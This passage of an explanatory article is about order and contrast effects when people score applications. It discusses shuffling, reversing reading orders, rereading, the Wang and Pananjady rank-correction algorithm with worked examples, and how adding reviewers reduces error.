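The improvement in scores would also be smaller than 40% suggests, because the candidate two places back would matter more. In the earlier example of their memory model, the last candidate made up 94% of the interviewer's standard when they were the more similar of the two, and about half when they were the less similar. When the two candidates' qualities are unrelated, the variance of the standard, as a share of the variance between candidates, falls from

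0.94² + 0.06² = 0.89 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

The typical error is proportional to the square root of these numbers, so it falls by about 25%, even though the last candidate's weight falls by nearly half. A foundation should also avoid alternating strong and weak applicants to try to balance them, because large differences in quality cause most of the contrast.

Shuffling applications stops the same people from being disadvantaged every time, as students with late surnames are when graders follow the alphabet. Wang and Pananjady point out that shuffling makes a competition fairer on average, but each competition still has only one order, and somebody has to go first. Shuffling doesn't make that applicant's score any more accurate.

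A foundation with two or more reviewers can also give each of them a different order. If they all read the same sequence, each will read a given applicant straight after the same brilliant one, and they will tend to make the same errors. Reversing the order for a second reviewer counters drift too. Suppose marks drift down steadily, as in the university coursework, so that the last of 200 applicants loses 0.8 standard deviations compared with the first. If one reviewer reads forwards and the other backwards, every applicant loses 0.4 on average, and the drift doesn't change the ranking. Reversing doesn't fully cancel the caution reviewers show at the start, because that caution fades quickly rather than steadily.

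### Breaks and second looks

In the German data, seeing someone else seemed to weaken the previous candidate's influence more than a break of the same length did. After giving a 9 or a 10, a reviewer could therefore reread an ordinary application from an earlier year. If the ordinary application deserves a 6, the outstanding one deserves a 10, and both resemble the next applicant's, rereading would lower her standard for that applicant from 10 to about 6.8 in the memory model. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would take only a few minutes each time.

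Letting reviewers revise their scores at the end is a common safeguard, but it isn't enough. The German grant interviewers could revise theirs, yet the previous candidate still had far more influence than the others. Wang and Pananjady add that revising puts a heavy load on memory, and that a judge could abuse it by marking down a favourite's rivals.

Reviewers can reopen written files, so a second pass doesn't have to depend on memory. It helps most if the reviewer reads in a new order and can't see her first scores, which may otherwise anchor her. Averaging the two scores then partly cancels the errors caused by neighbouring files, but not those caused by her lasting preferences. When there isn't time to reread everything, the first twenty files are the best choice, because early scores are the least reliable.

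### Correcting the scores afterwards

Wang and Pananjady propose a way to correct scores without extra work from reviewers. They assume that reviewers follow the rule described earlier, with some random error, so an applicant who ranks r-th from the bottom among the first t gets a score of about r / (t + 1), on a scale from 0 to 1.

The algorithm applies this rule in reverse. For each score, it finds the rank at which the rule would give the closest score, and inserts the applicant at that rank among those already placed. It never changes the order of earlier applicants. In the following example, the reviewer follows the rule exactly, and the true order from weakest to strongest is A, E, B, C, D.

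| Applicant, in reading order | Score | Rank from the bottom that fits the score | List so far, weakest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1 of 1 | A |
| B | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2 of 2 | A, B |
| C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3 of 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4 of 4 | A, B, C, D |
| E | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2 of 5 | A, E, B, C, D |

The raw scores put E last, below A, because A came first and got a cautious 0.50, while E came after three stronger applicants. The algorithm recovers the true order. Real scores are less exact, and small errors matter more in a long pile. If a reviewer rounds to the nearest tenth of the scale, her score can be off by 0.05, enough to move an applicant about ten places among 200.

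An experienced reviewer also starts with her own standard. The algorithm can account for this by counting her as having already read a certain number of files. If that number is 50, the first applicant can score anywhere from 1/52 to 51/52, and the algorithm changes the reviewer's ranking very little. The foundation has to estimate this number, for example by having two reviewers read the same sequence and choosing values that bring their corrected rankings closest together.

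Wang and Pananjady tested the method on people who judged the sizes of circles one at a time and could not go back. The results depended on the order in which the circles appeared.

In the first experiment, 240 people saw five circles in every possible order. The raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm corrected too much. In the second, 50 people rated ten circles. Those who started with five small ones gave the last five an average of 9.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 among those who started with large ones. The algorithm did better than the raw scores in this experiment, but only when it assumed a suitable amount of earlier experience, such as five or ten circles.

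The third experiment used five circles. Half of the 100 participants saw the smallest circle first and the second smallest last, like A and E in the table. Only 10 of those 50 rated the two circles in the right order, and 16 rated them wrongly even though they correctly remembered which was larger. The algorithm again did better than the raw scores.

The algorithm was therefore most useful when the order was unlucky. Across all orders, it made the ranking worse, and a foundation that shuffles its files should expect the same. It also doesn't correct contrast effects, because its model gives the previous applicant no special weight. Wang and Pananjady recommend using it to prompt discussion, so that a committee looks again at applicants whose corrected and raw rankings differ. That seems sensible, since nobody has yet tried it on real applications.

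### Adding reviewers

Averaging several independent scores reduces the error from neighbouring files without anyone knowing which scores were wrong. Suppose that whoever came before an applicant shifts each reviewer's score by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points and an average of zero. If n reviewers read in different random orders, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

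0.6 / √n.

If all the reviewers also score society leaders half a point too high, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error. The mean squared error for a leader is then 0.36 / n + 0.5².

| Reviewers | Neighbour error, different orders | Neighbour error, same order for all | Mean squared error for a leader, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
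| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The third column assumes the extreme case, in which the same neighbouring application shifts every reviewer's score by the same amount, so this error is as large with eight reviewers as with one.

Under this formula, halving the error takes four times as many reviewers, so a foundation that already uses three would need twelve. Radbruch and Schiprowski similarly found in a simulation that both German organisations would have needed about ten interviews per candidate instead of three to halve the influence of the preceding candidates on who got a grant or a job. Extra interviews also average out differences in harshness, mood and taste, a benefit the simulation leaves out.

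Few organisations can give every candidate ten interviews, so Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest flagging the decisions most likely to be wrong. A simple system would flag a score if the reviewer had just seen an unusually strong or weak candidate and the final result depended on that score. Those candidates would then get another interview or a longer discussion. Similarly, a scholarship foundation with 200 files could have two people read all of them and two more read only the 40 that were flagged or closest to the cut-off. That takes 480 readings, compared with 800 if four people read everything.

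When there is a cut-off, adding reviewers can make a shared bias more damaging. In this example, a society leader who deserves a 7.6 has a 57% chance of reaching the cut-off of 8 with one reviewer and a 68% chance with the average of eight reviewers.

The foundation could test for such a bias by removing the mention of leadership from a random half of the copies it sends out. If leaders score higher when reviewers can see that they led a society, the difference shows how much credit leadership is getting, and the foundation can decide whether it deserves that much.
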